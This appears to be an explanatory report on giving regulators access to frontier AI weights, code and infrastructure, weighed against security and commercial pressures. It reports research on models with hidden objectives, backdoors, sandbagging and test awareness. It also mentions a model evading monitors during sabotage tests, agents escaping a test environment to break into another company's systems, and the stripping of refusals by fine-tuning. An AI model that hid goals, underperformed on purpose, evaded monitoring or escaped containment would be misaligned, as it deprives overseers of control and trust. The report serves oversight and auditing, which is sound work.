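# Disclosure of frontier AI model weights and code to regulators under national security and commercial pressure

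## What does disclosing model weights and code mean?

Disclosing a frontier AI model's weights and code means letting an outside body examine the model's internal parts instead of relying on the developer's reports. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually keep their frontier models on servers they control and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which receives a customer's text and returns the model's answer. The outside body, or overseer, may be a regulator, a government testing institute, a security agency or an expert appointed by one of these.

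Most outside evaluators see little more of a model than customers do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that developers often let evaluators only send queries and read outputs, and give them limited technical information and days instead of weeks to work. Deeper access could mean anything from a confidential document to a complete copy of the model on a government's machines. These forms of access differ so much in what they reveal and the risks they create that it makes little sense to be for or against disclosure in general.

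### The parts of a model and what each is worth alone

The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and a computer combines them with an input to produce an answer. They are the most valuable part of the model. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and most of what that money buys ends up in the weights. A RAND study by Nevo and colleagues, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), says that in some cases a thief could use the full model "at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it". Anyone holding the weights also needs suitable hardware and has to know the architecture, meaning how the layers of numbers fit together. Someone who has all of that can run the model without restrictions, modify it, or study it to build a competitor, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention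 of Export Control Agencies* explains. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends protecting every stage from data to architecture, but names the weights after final training as an attacker's most likely immediate target.

Source code is the human-readable programs used to train and run the model, and its value depends much more on who has it than the value of the weights does. Training code prepares the data and adjusts the weights. It can't produce a model without data and computing power, so a criminal group would gain almost nothing from it. A rival laboratory with its own chips and data could gain a good deal, because the code records methods that the developer may have found only after many failed experiments and that can be used again for the next model.

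Inference code loads the finished weights and serves answers. Much of it is already freely available. For instance, the open-source project vLLM publishes the commands for running Kimi K2, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download. A developer's private inference code is valuable mainly because it saves money. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) lists higher throughput and a lower cost per unit of text as benefits of efficient serving. A closed model's inference code is also valuable because it may reveal the model's unpublished architecture.

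Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the model has been trained to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs, such as classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a person who takes only the weights does not get the classifiers, and can remove the refusals by training the model further on relatively few examples while keeping its full capabilities. A person who takes only the classifiers does not get a powerful model, but could use a private copy of them to test attacks on the public product until one gets through.

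Hosting infrastructure (the servers, networks, permissions and logs) contains no capability either, but a description of it would help a thief plan a route to the weights. An overseer can use the description to check whether the model under examination is the one customers get.

### Six levels of access

| Level | What the overseer sees | What leaves the developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The developer's account of data, tests, safeguards and management | The contents of the documents |
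| Black-box queries | Outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Outputs |
| Queries with safeguards reduced | Answers that the public product would refuse or block | Hazardous answers, and knowledge of what the safeguards hold back |
| Fine-tuning through the developer | Behaviour after further training on the overseer's examples | Knowledge of which training unlocks which behaviour |
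| White-box inspection on the developer's machines | Internal computations, weights and classifiers | Measurements and findings, but no complete copy |
| Custody of a copy | Whatever the overseer can extract from the weights on its own machines | The weights |

Documents vary in how much they reveal. For internal test results, Charnock and colleagues' scale runs from a yes-or-no statement to full test reports and transcripts. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a yes-or-no statement confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends the list of possible disclosures to board minutes, staff interviews and logs of computing use. The overseer has to trust that such records are complete. A developer that hands over its full method of selecting training data has also disclosed something a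 competitor could copy, even if it shares no weights.

Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs without seeing the model's internals. It gives overseers an advantage over ordinary customers if they get it before release, while the developer can still change its plans. Overseers cannot test every possible input, so whether they find problems depends partly on how good their questions are.

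When a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, an overseer also cannot tell whether the model is unable to help or has learned to decline. Developers can resolve this by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and by switching off the classifiers. The overseer still sees only outputs. But Charnock and colleagues warn that a dishonest evaluator could use the helpful-only version in a real attack, so this level needs more trust than its place near the top of the table suggests.

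In fine-tuning through the developer, the overseer sends training examples, the developer uses them to adjust a version of the model on its own machines, and the overseer queries the result. This can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. At about this level of access, developers may also return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model estimates each possible next fragment of text to be. These improve the measurements, but evaluators can sometimes use them to infer the model's size and parts of its architecture.

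White-box access lets the overseer inspect, and sometimes modify, the model's weights and internal computations. The overseer can read activations, the intermediate values the network produces as it processes an input, and gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would alter the result. The overseer doesn't need a copy of the model to do this. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls access "de facto white-box" when the overseer can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses the same category. Even with this restriction, a stream of activations and gradients can help a skilled person reconstruct parts of the model.

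Researchers define the labels in the table differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* counts fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as "grey-box", their term for partial access to internals. Charnock and colleagues count the model's written reasoning as black-box access, but Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. An agreement to provide "grey-box access" therefore leaves much unclear unless it also lists the permitted methods.

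Custody means possessing a copy, physical or digital, as distinct from having permission to examine one. An overseer with custody can run tests at any time without the developer watching, which makes it more independent, but it must also find the hardware and guard the copy. A developer can cancel an account or end a site visit, but it cannot reliably confirm that someone else has deleted a file. Legal wording does not always distinguish custody from permission to examine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) includes "access to model weights" among the forms of access the Commission may request, which could mean inspecting the weights on the developer's servers or receiving a copy.

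### How large is a copy?

Developers seldom publish the size of closed models, so Kimi K2 is a convenient example. It has about one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct* notes that Moonshot ships them in an eight-bit format, or one byte each. The weights therefore take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive. Copying them would take about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, or a little over two hours over a network link of one gigabit per second.

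Running the model takes far more equipment. The weights have to fit in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, and the model needs further memory for the text it is working on. vLLM lists 16 Nvidia H800 chips as the smallest deployment for long inputs. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 hold 1,280 gigabytes, while eight could not hold the weights alone. Serving many users at once takes more chips, such as the 128 used in the LMSYS deployment.

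Compression reduces the hardware needed to run a model. NVIDIA publishes a setup for a later version, Kimi K2.6, that stores most weights in about half a byte each and runs on eight H200 chips or four of the newer B200s. Larger models need more hardware. AMD puts the weights of Kimi K3, a 2026 model, at about 1.56 terabytes, which would still fit on one drive. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* reports that the model's developer recommends 64 or more accelerators to run it.

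The hardware requirement would stop most individuals from running a stray copy, but it would hardly slow a government or a large company, for which 16 accelerators is a small purchase. Those are the recipients that worry developers most, and for them, having a copy is close to having a working model.

### Disclosure, publication and use

Giving information to a regulator is different from publishing it, though people call both "transparency". Brundage and colleagues use that word only for full public disclosure, not for private disclosure to a regulator. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a similar separation in the EU's AI Act, where sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality and the public gets a summary of the training content. Publishing a model's weights makes it an open-weight model, such as Kimi K2, which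 anyone may download and nobody can recall. Even then, the training code and data may stay secret.

Access to inspect a model is also different from access to use it. A ministry that buys a subscription can draft letters or search for flaws in its own software, but it learns roughly what any customer learns about the model. An inspector needs things a customer doesn't, such as a version that doesn't refuse requests or a view of the model's activations. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 analysis from the British defence think tank, distinguishes access for governments that want to assess a model, for independent evaluators, and for security teams that want a strong model to defend their own systems.

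A government can want both early use of a model and technical inspection of it. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary government preview of certain models before release, but RUSI points out that there is no public account of what the preview involves. "Preview" could mean either early use or inspection.

### Who receives the access

The recipient's powers matter to a developer about as much as the depth of access. Civilian regulators can compel and punish developers. For example, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, can evaluate a model and request access to it, including source code, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page. The Commission can also fine the developer. It has a published duty of secrecy under Article 78 of the Act, which requires the Commission and others who apply the law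 to protect trade secrets, including source code, with some exceptions (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*).

Testing institutes such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test frontier models mainly by agreement with developers. They do not fine anyone for what they find, which probably makes deeper access easier to negotiate. However, developers generally grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, according to Brundage and colleagues. The public rarely sees these contracts, so outsiders can seldom check the terms.

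A security agency can keep secret even the threshold for reviewing a model. The threshold for the American preview is classified, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. A security agency may also have operational uses for a capable model, which a civilian regulator normally does not, so a developer may reasonably ask whether the agency wants access to inspect the model or to use it.

A foreign regulator answers to another state's courts and legislature. For an American developer, the EU's AI Office is both foreign and civilian, and sharing controlled technology with it may count as an export under US law. European confidentiality rules bind the office, but the American government still has an interest in where the weights go.

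Appointed experts come from outside the government and may work for several clients. An expert who has evaluated one company's model can carry what they learned to the next company, even without taking files or intending harm. The European Commission's rules, in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, deal with conflicts of interest and careless storage better than with what experts remember. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership and staff, and the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. It must also assess the expert's information security, and it may end the appointment if that security fails.

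### Two pressures

States want to keep capabilities from their rivals and companies want to keep their lead over competitors, and both pressures affect every choice among these levels and recipients. *AI Security Priorities* describes theft of weights as a threat to both the developer's business and its country's position, since a rival state could erase what may be years of advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says no theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, so the concern is based on the value of a copy and on doubts about current security.

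National security and commercial interests diverge when a developer's own government asks to see its model. The government may want access before anyone else, and the company may agree because giving early access helps it win government contracts. The same company may resist a foreign regulator that asks for less access, if that regulator can fine it.

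## What can an overseer learn from weights and code that it cannot learn otherwise?

White-box access helps most when an overseer suspects that a model behaves differently in tests than it does elsewhere. It adds little on questions about average behaviour, such as whether a model treats two groups of job applicants alike. Source code and server records help answer other questions, such as which model customers actually get and whether its safeguards are running.

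### The 2024 argument for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published by Stephen Casper and others in January 2024, argues for white-box audits. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models then had only black-box access and a few documents. According to the paper, auditors with black-box access can test only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they miss rare failures. A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. And auditors can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, so they may not know which of the two produced a refusal.

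An auditor with access to the internals can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, where a black-box tester has to guess and retry. The auditor can also look for the internal process behind an unwanted output, or train the model a little further to bring out dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues classify source code separately, as "outside-the-box" access, along with training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor who has only the weights still doesn't know how the developer chose the data or the results of its tests.

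The paper based its argument mostly on what each technique requires. Researchers have since run experiments with faults they planted themselves, so they know the right answer. The results support some of the argument and complicate the rest. Access has changed less, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still described outside access to internals and source code as "currently highly limited".

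### Finding a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a language model to pursue and conceal an objective, reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model is scored instead of doing the task well. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). A team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while the team limited to an API did not (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

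The result is striking, but only one team worked through the API, and its failure may owe something to its members or to luck. Every team that succeeded had both the weights and the training data, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. If the training documents described the objective, searching them might have been enough. The game also included no benign models, unlike the later one in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), so it didn't measure how often a team would wrongly accuse one. A deliberately planted objective may also be easier to recognise than one that emerges by accident.

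Sheshadri and colleagues studied the question on a larger scale in February 2026. They trained 56 models to show one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per run. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. That tool used a second model to write many varied fragments of raw text for the target model to continue.

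White-box tools, which read or alter a model's internals, don't always beat black-box ones. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made results slightly worse on models trained more strongly not to confess. The most successful tool still needs more than a chat window, because it bypasses the format in which the model answers as an assistant, and a developer would have to permit that. The auditing agent ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models and often drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence, so a skilled human team might learn more from the internals.

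Backdoors are behaviours that appear only after a secret trigger. They are hard to find from outputs because a tester has to stumble on the trigger. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on sabotaged models, argues that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss. It also warns that full audits of the largest models are expensive and that an adversary could design a backdoor to evade detection.

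### Bringing out hidden capabilities

Training a model further can be more useful than reading its internals when the concern is a dangerous capability. Taylor and colleagues, from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability in a test. One team prepared five versions of an open-weight model. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag.

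A second team had 160 person-hours to tell the models apart. It could query them and use probes, which are small programs trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified one of the five correctly. The probes gave the right signal on one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms, and the team found them hard to trust.

The team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the others, so the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

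A regulator may not need to make that distinction. If it wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and a little training raises the model's score, the higher score is the relevant one. But Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that come to underperform without anyone intending it. They also tested only one team of detectors, which is too few for a reliable error rate.

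Fine-tuning through the developer would be enough to recover hidden performance, provided the developer allows training on the dangerous subject itself. In the experiment, training on tests where the models already performed honestly did not recover it. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially useful for models that customers can modify themselves, because it shows what those customers could produce.

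### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves much the same outside it. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes an experiment that Apollo, which evaluates models for deception, ran with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed passages of reasoning in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Users can't edit a model's reasoning in this way through an ordinary API, but a developer could allow this without handing over the weights.

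A model can also detect that it is being tested without writing so. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found this unwritten awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model put it into words in 0.8%. Someone reading only the written reasoning would have missed most instances of awareness. Apollo has an interest in wider access for evaluators, but these figures come from Anthropic.

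In February 2026, examining a model's internals affected how Anthropic read its own test results. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with test awareness and repeated its behavioural tests. The altered model cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful instructions. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic concluded that the model might take part in misuse more often in real use than the ordinary tests suggested. It also gave a more reassuring explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as careful with real users.

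An overseer cannot make that comparison with ordinary queries. However, the developer did the work itself, so an overseer with black-box access would have to trust the result. The effect of test awareness on behaviour may also stay small. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the internals of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far had only modest effects.

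The written reasoning of at least one leading model has become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could sandbag (deliberately underperform) without detection and sometimes got past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the system card calls the overall decrease in monitorability "substantial".

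OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests that told the model to evade its monitors, and the company also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. Even so, OpenAI concluded that auditing methods need to go beyond the chain of thought. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would copy and extend Astra's reported design, a "looped transformer", until humans could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. Activations would then become much more important as evidence, although tools built for today's models may not work on such designs.

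### Checking the product and its safeguards

Developers keep many versions of a model, and an assessment is of limited use if the overseer tested a different version from the one customers use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions snapshots from various points in training and a version without safeguards. It says the evaluations used the final snapshot with safeguards unless otherwise noted. A reader outside the company cannot check this.

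Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection improved on average by 0.08 when the auditor also saw the raw score behind each answer. It improved by a further 0.06 with the internal layer nearest the output and 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. A developer can fake an answer more easily than many layers of internal values that fit together. However, the experiment used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and it tested swapped answers rather than swapped models.

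An overseer could check whether a company is running the same frontier model that the overseer tested. It would compute a short digital fingerprint of the tested weights and compare it with a fingerprint of the weights loaded on the servers that handle customers' requests. This requires access to those servers and to the code that loads the model. A copy of the weights in a government data centre would not be enough, because the overseer could not tell from it what the company is running.

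An overseer that can query the model and its classifiers separately can also test how much protection remains when one of them fails. Charnock and colleagues add that deeper access lets evaluators aim their tests at weak points in the safeguards. The overseer can learn from source code and configuration files whether the classifiers should run on every request or only for some products, and from the logs whether they ran as intended.

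After an incident, investigators need access to the particular model that was involved. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they had less access to it than a customer normally has to a public model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

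### The case for relying on outputs

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. They see strengths in it because the outputs come from the actual system, the method works on any design, and the developer risks less than it would by disclosing the internals. They ask when an auditor needs stronger access.

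Access to a model's internals seems to add little to measurements of fairness. When Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently small classifiers treated two groups, access to internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing program was large enough. This is expected, since the gap between two groups is an average of outputs. According to Casper and colleagues, Google claimed more broadly in 2021, while lobbying over the draft EU AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. That is plausible for measured performance, but it doesn't help an overseer who wants to know whether a classifier is running or whether a test result was genuine.

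Methods for reading a model's internals are also immature. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. With access to one internal layer, 100 example transcripts gave a score of 0.92 on the same scale, against 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts without it. In most of the models, further layers added almost nothing, so an overseer would have gained little by demanding all of them. But on kinds of lie that were missing from the training examples, the probes' average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind they did little better than guessing. A regulator will seldom know in advance which kinds of lie to train for.

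Many overseers also lack the accelerators, software and engineers to use the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the raw output of their interpretability tools in several stages before their agent could use it. A small institute would probably learn more from a month of careful queries to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests than from weights it can barely run.

These difficulties are reasons not to give every overseer a copy. They are weaker reasons for limiting overseers to the model's outputs, because the developer already has the hardware, software and people who understand the model. Apollo Research proposes giving outside evaluators access equivalent to what the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. The overseer would still have to trust that the developer ran the requested procedure on the right model,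 which is easier to check on-site than through an API.

### Matching questions to access

| Regulatory question | Access needed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat groups of people differently on average? | Black-box queries in large numbers | Rare cases |
| What could the model do without its refusals, or after further training? | Queries with safeguards reduced, and fine-tuning through the developer | Whether the training brought out everything |
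| Does the model behave better in tests than in real use? | Editable reasoning at least, and white-box inspection for awareness the model doesn't write down | How far the internal signals predict behaviour |
| Does the model have a hidden objective or a backdoor? | White-box inspection and training data, together with raw-text queries | A clean result does not rule one out |
| Do the safeguards work as described? | Separate queries to the model and the classifiers, plus source code and logs | Attacks nobody has tried |
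| Is the tested model the deployed one? | Fingerprints of the weights and inspection of the live servers | Changes after the inspection |
| Did the developer train and test the model as it claims? | Training code, data records and internal test results | Whether the records are complete |

None of these questions requires custody in principle. Several of the experiments used open-weight models that anyone can download, but the researchers queried them, trained them and read their activations, and a developer can let a regulator do all of that on the developer's machines. Custody lets a regulator work independently, which matters most when it suspects the developer of deceiving it. Even then, a copy won't show which model the company is serving to customers.

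## Why does commercial competition make developers reluctant?

A developer can answer most of an overseer's questions without handing over a copy of its model. It may still refuse to answer them, because an inspector could later work for a competitor and bring valuable knowledge there. If the inspector remembered even one setting from the training code, that might save the competitor months of work.

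### What a rival could do with each secret

Developers protect most of this knowledge as trade secrets. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. Unlike a patent, a trade secret gives no protection against a competitor that discovers the same thing independently or reverse-engineers a product it obtained lawfully. Showing a secret to a regulator that has a duty of confidentiality does not normally end the protection. But if the secret then becomes public, a court can award damages but cannot make it secret again.

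The weights reveal much of the architecture, such as the number and size of the layers. A rival could copy a good design in its next model and skip the experiments that led to it. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot credits changes in architecture for the improvements in its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot had a reason to say so, since American companies were accusing it of copying them. It also publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so it evidently doesn't think its business depends on hiding their design.

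Training methods probably keep their value longest, because a rival can reuse them in later models. Stolen weights lose much of their commercial value when a better model appears, so a competitor with its own chips might prefer the training code.

Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year on running its models for customers and finds a way to do it 20% more cheaply. It can keep the $1 billion it saves or use it to undercut its competitors, until one of them learns the method. The developer may never find out, because outsiders see only that the competitor has lowered its prices.

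Some safeguards protect the developer's business, although safeguards generally seem less valuable to a competitor because few customers pay for refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes classifiers for detecting customers who collect the model's answers to train their own model. A company that wanted to do this could use the classifiers' code to learn how to avoid detection.

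### How short is a lead?

Leads at the frontier are short, so a developer has little time to earn money from being ahead. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability and tracks which model ranks highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models led between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

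A company's lead can last longer than a model's because the company's next model may be the one that overtakes it. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI released o1, which led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. GPT-5's 61-day lead ended the day OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro. The index also counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and Epoch notes that several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

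Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months.

Both figures may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags in some skills, including six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October 2026) and about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning (September 2026).

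### How can a lead erode without a leak?

Rivals can also learn from a model's answers. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it through ordinary customer accounts without seeing the weights.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, mostly aimed at skills such as coding, reasoning and using software tools. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts that month, according to Just Security.

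The US government then made the accusation itself. In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote to federal agencies about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: the three that Anthropic had accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They also called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop.

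According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures. It described distillation as a neutral and common technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's gains. American developers have also faced complaints about using other people's work, and Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusation alongside the company's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

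The ministry's defence of the technique doesn't answer Anthropic's claim about fraudulent accounts. The number of exchanges measures how much a company collected, not how much its models improved. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into industry. But The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* explains that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

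Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation mostly affect the refinement of existing models, while limits on computing power affect the large training runs behind new ones. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Distillation seems to help companies catch up, but they still need to train strong models of their own.

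A developer that refuses an inspection will therefore still lose part of its lead through its own product. It also has a reason to be careful about which outputs it shares with an overseer. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and OpenAI says it stopped an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models. An overseer may need the same reasoning to check whether a model recognises a test.

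An overseer's ordinary testing can look like distillation. Anthropic identifies distillation partly by large numbers of repetitive prompts on a few subjects, and a thorough evaluation of one dangerous capability could produce the same pattern. The developer may therefore have to exempt the overseer's account from its monitoring, and anyone who broke into that account could then collect answers unnoticed.

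### When is it cheaper to refuse?

A developer might decide whether to grant access by comparing the expected loss from a leak with the expected fine for refusing. Let p be the chance that granting access causes a leak, L the loss from that leak, q the chance of a fine for refusing, and F the fine. The developer refuses if p × L is greater than q × F, which is the same as p being greater than q × F ÷ L.

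Suppose that being ahead is worth $10 billion a year to the developer, and that a leak would shorten its lead by four months, as in Epoch's estimate for open-weight models. L is then about $3.3 billion. Suppose also that the developer's yearly turnover is $40 billion and that it faces a fine of 3% of turnover, the general ceiling under the EU's AI Act. F is then $1.2 billion. If the fine is certain, the developer should refuse only if it puts the chance of a leak above 36%. If the chance of a fine is 5%, that threshold falls to 1.8%.

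| Lead lost in a leak | L | Break-even p if the fine is certain | Break-even p if q is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | $1.35 billion | 89% | 4.5% |
| Four months | $3.3 billion | 36% | 1.8% |
| Six months | $5 billion | 24% | 1.2% |

In this example, the chance of a fine matters more than the length of the lead. If a regulator seldom punishes refusals, developers have a reason to refuse even fairly safe inspections. Adding overseers also raises the risk of a leak. If five overseers each bring an independent 1% chance, the combined chance is about 4.9%, well above the 1.8% break-even point for a four-month lead.

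The calculation leaves out several consequences of refusing. For instance, a regulator might exclude the model from its market. If a fifth of the developer's revenue came from that market, the developer would risk losing another $8 billion a year. Treating all of that as lost profit raises the break-even chance from 1.8% to about 14%. The developer could also damage its reputation and lose the benefits of cooperating. Even after the developer pays a fine, the regulator can ask again.

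Some other factors the calculation omits make refusal more attractive. Regulators often fine companies less than the maximum, and the developer could lose its advantage in several later models if a training method leaked. L also includes only the developer's own losses, not the harm to other people if a leak helped criminals, so an access arrangement that suits the company could still be too risky for the public.

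Nobody has a reliable figure for p, which depends heavily on the form of access.

### Why doesn't silence count against a developer?

Economic theory gives a reason to expect companies to disclose even without the threat of a fine. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each can prove its score at no cost. If all of them stay silent, customers assume the average, 60. The developers with 80 and 100 then gain by proving their scores. Customers now expect an average of 40 from the other three, so the developer with 60 proves its score, and then the one with 40 does too. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, and customers can guess its score because the others have disclosed theirs.

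Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman described it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In both papers, a seller can withhold information but cannot lie, because buyers can check its claims. When a seller stays silent, buyers assume the worst that is consistent with its silence, so every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose.

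Frontier developers don't meet these conditions, partly because disclosure is costly. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) shows that such a cost stops unravelling partway. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and proving one costs the equivalent of 20 points, every developer below 40 stays silent. A developer scoring exactly 40 would be left with 20 after the cost, the same score customers expect from a silent developer. At a cost of 50 points or more, nobody discloses anything. A developer that had to show its training code to prove its model was safe might well face a cost that high.

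Customers also can't check most claims about a model's internals, and they may not know whether the developer has investigated a problem. A company that never looked for hidden objectives can honestly say it found none. Even when people know that someone is withholding information, they may be too trusting. In a laboratory experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin found that people who received no information underestimated how bad things were (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021).

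In the original models, the seller also has only one audience, but a frontier developer that publishes evidence to reassure customers reveals it to competitors too. A trusted overseer could reduce this problem by examining the evidence privately and publishing only its conclusion. Good developers could then prove their quality while revealing less to competitors, and customers would have more reason to be suspicious of developers that didn't.

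### Does it help if rivals know who is ahead?

Inspections could also affect safety by revealing how close competitors are to each other. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a version of this effect in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster.

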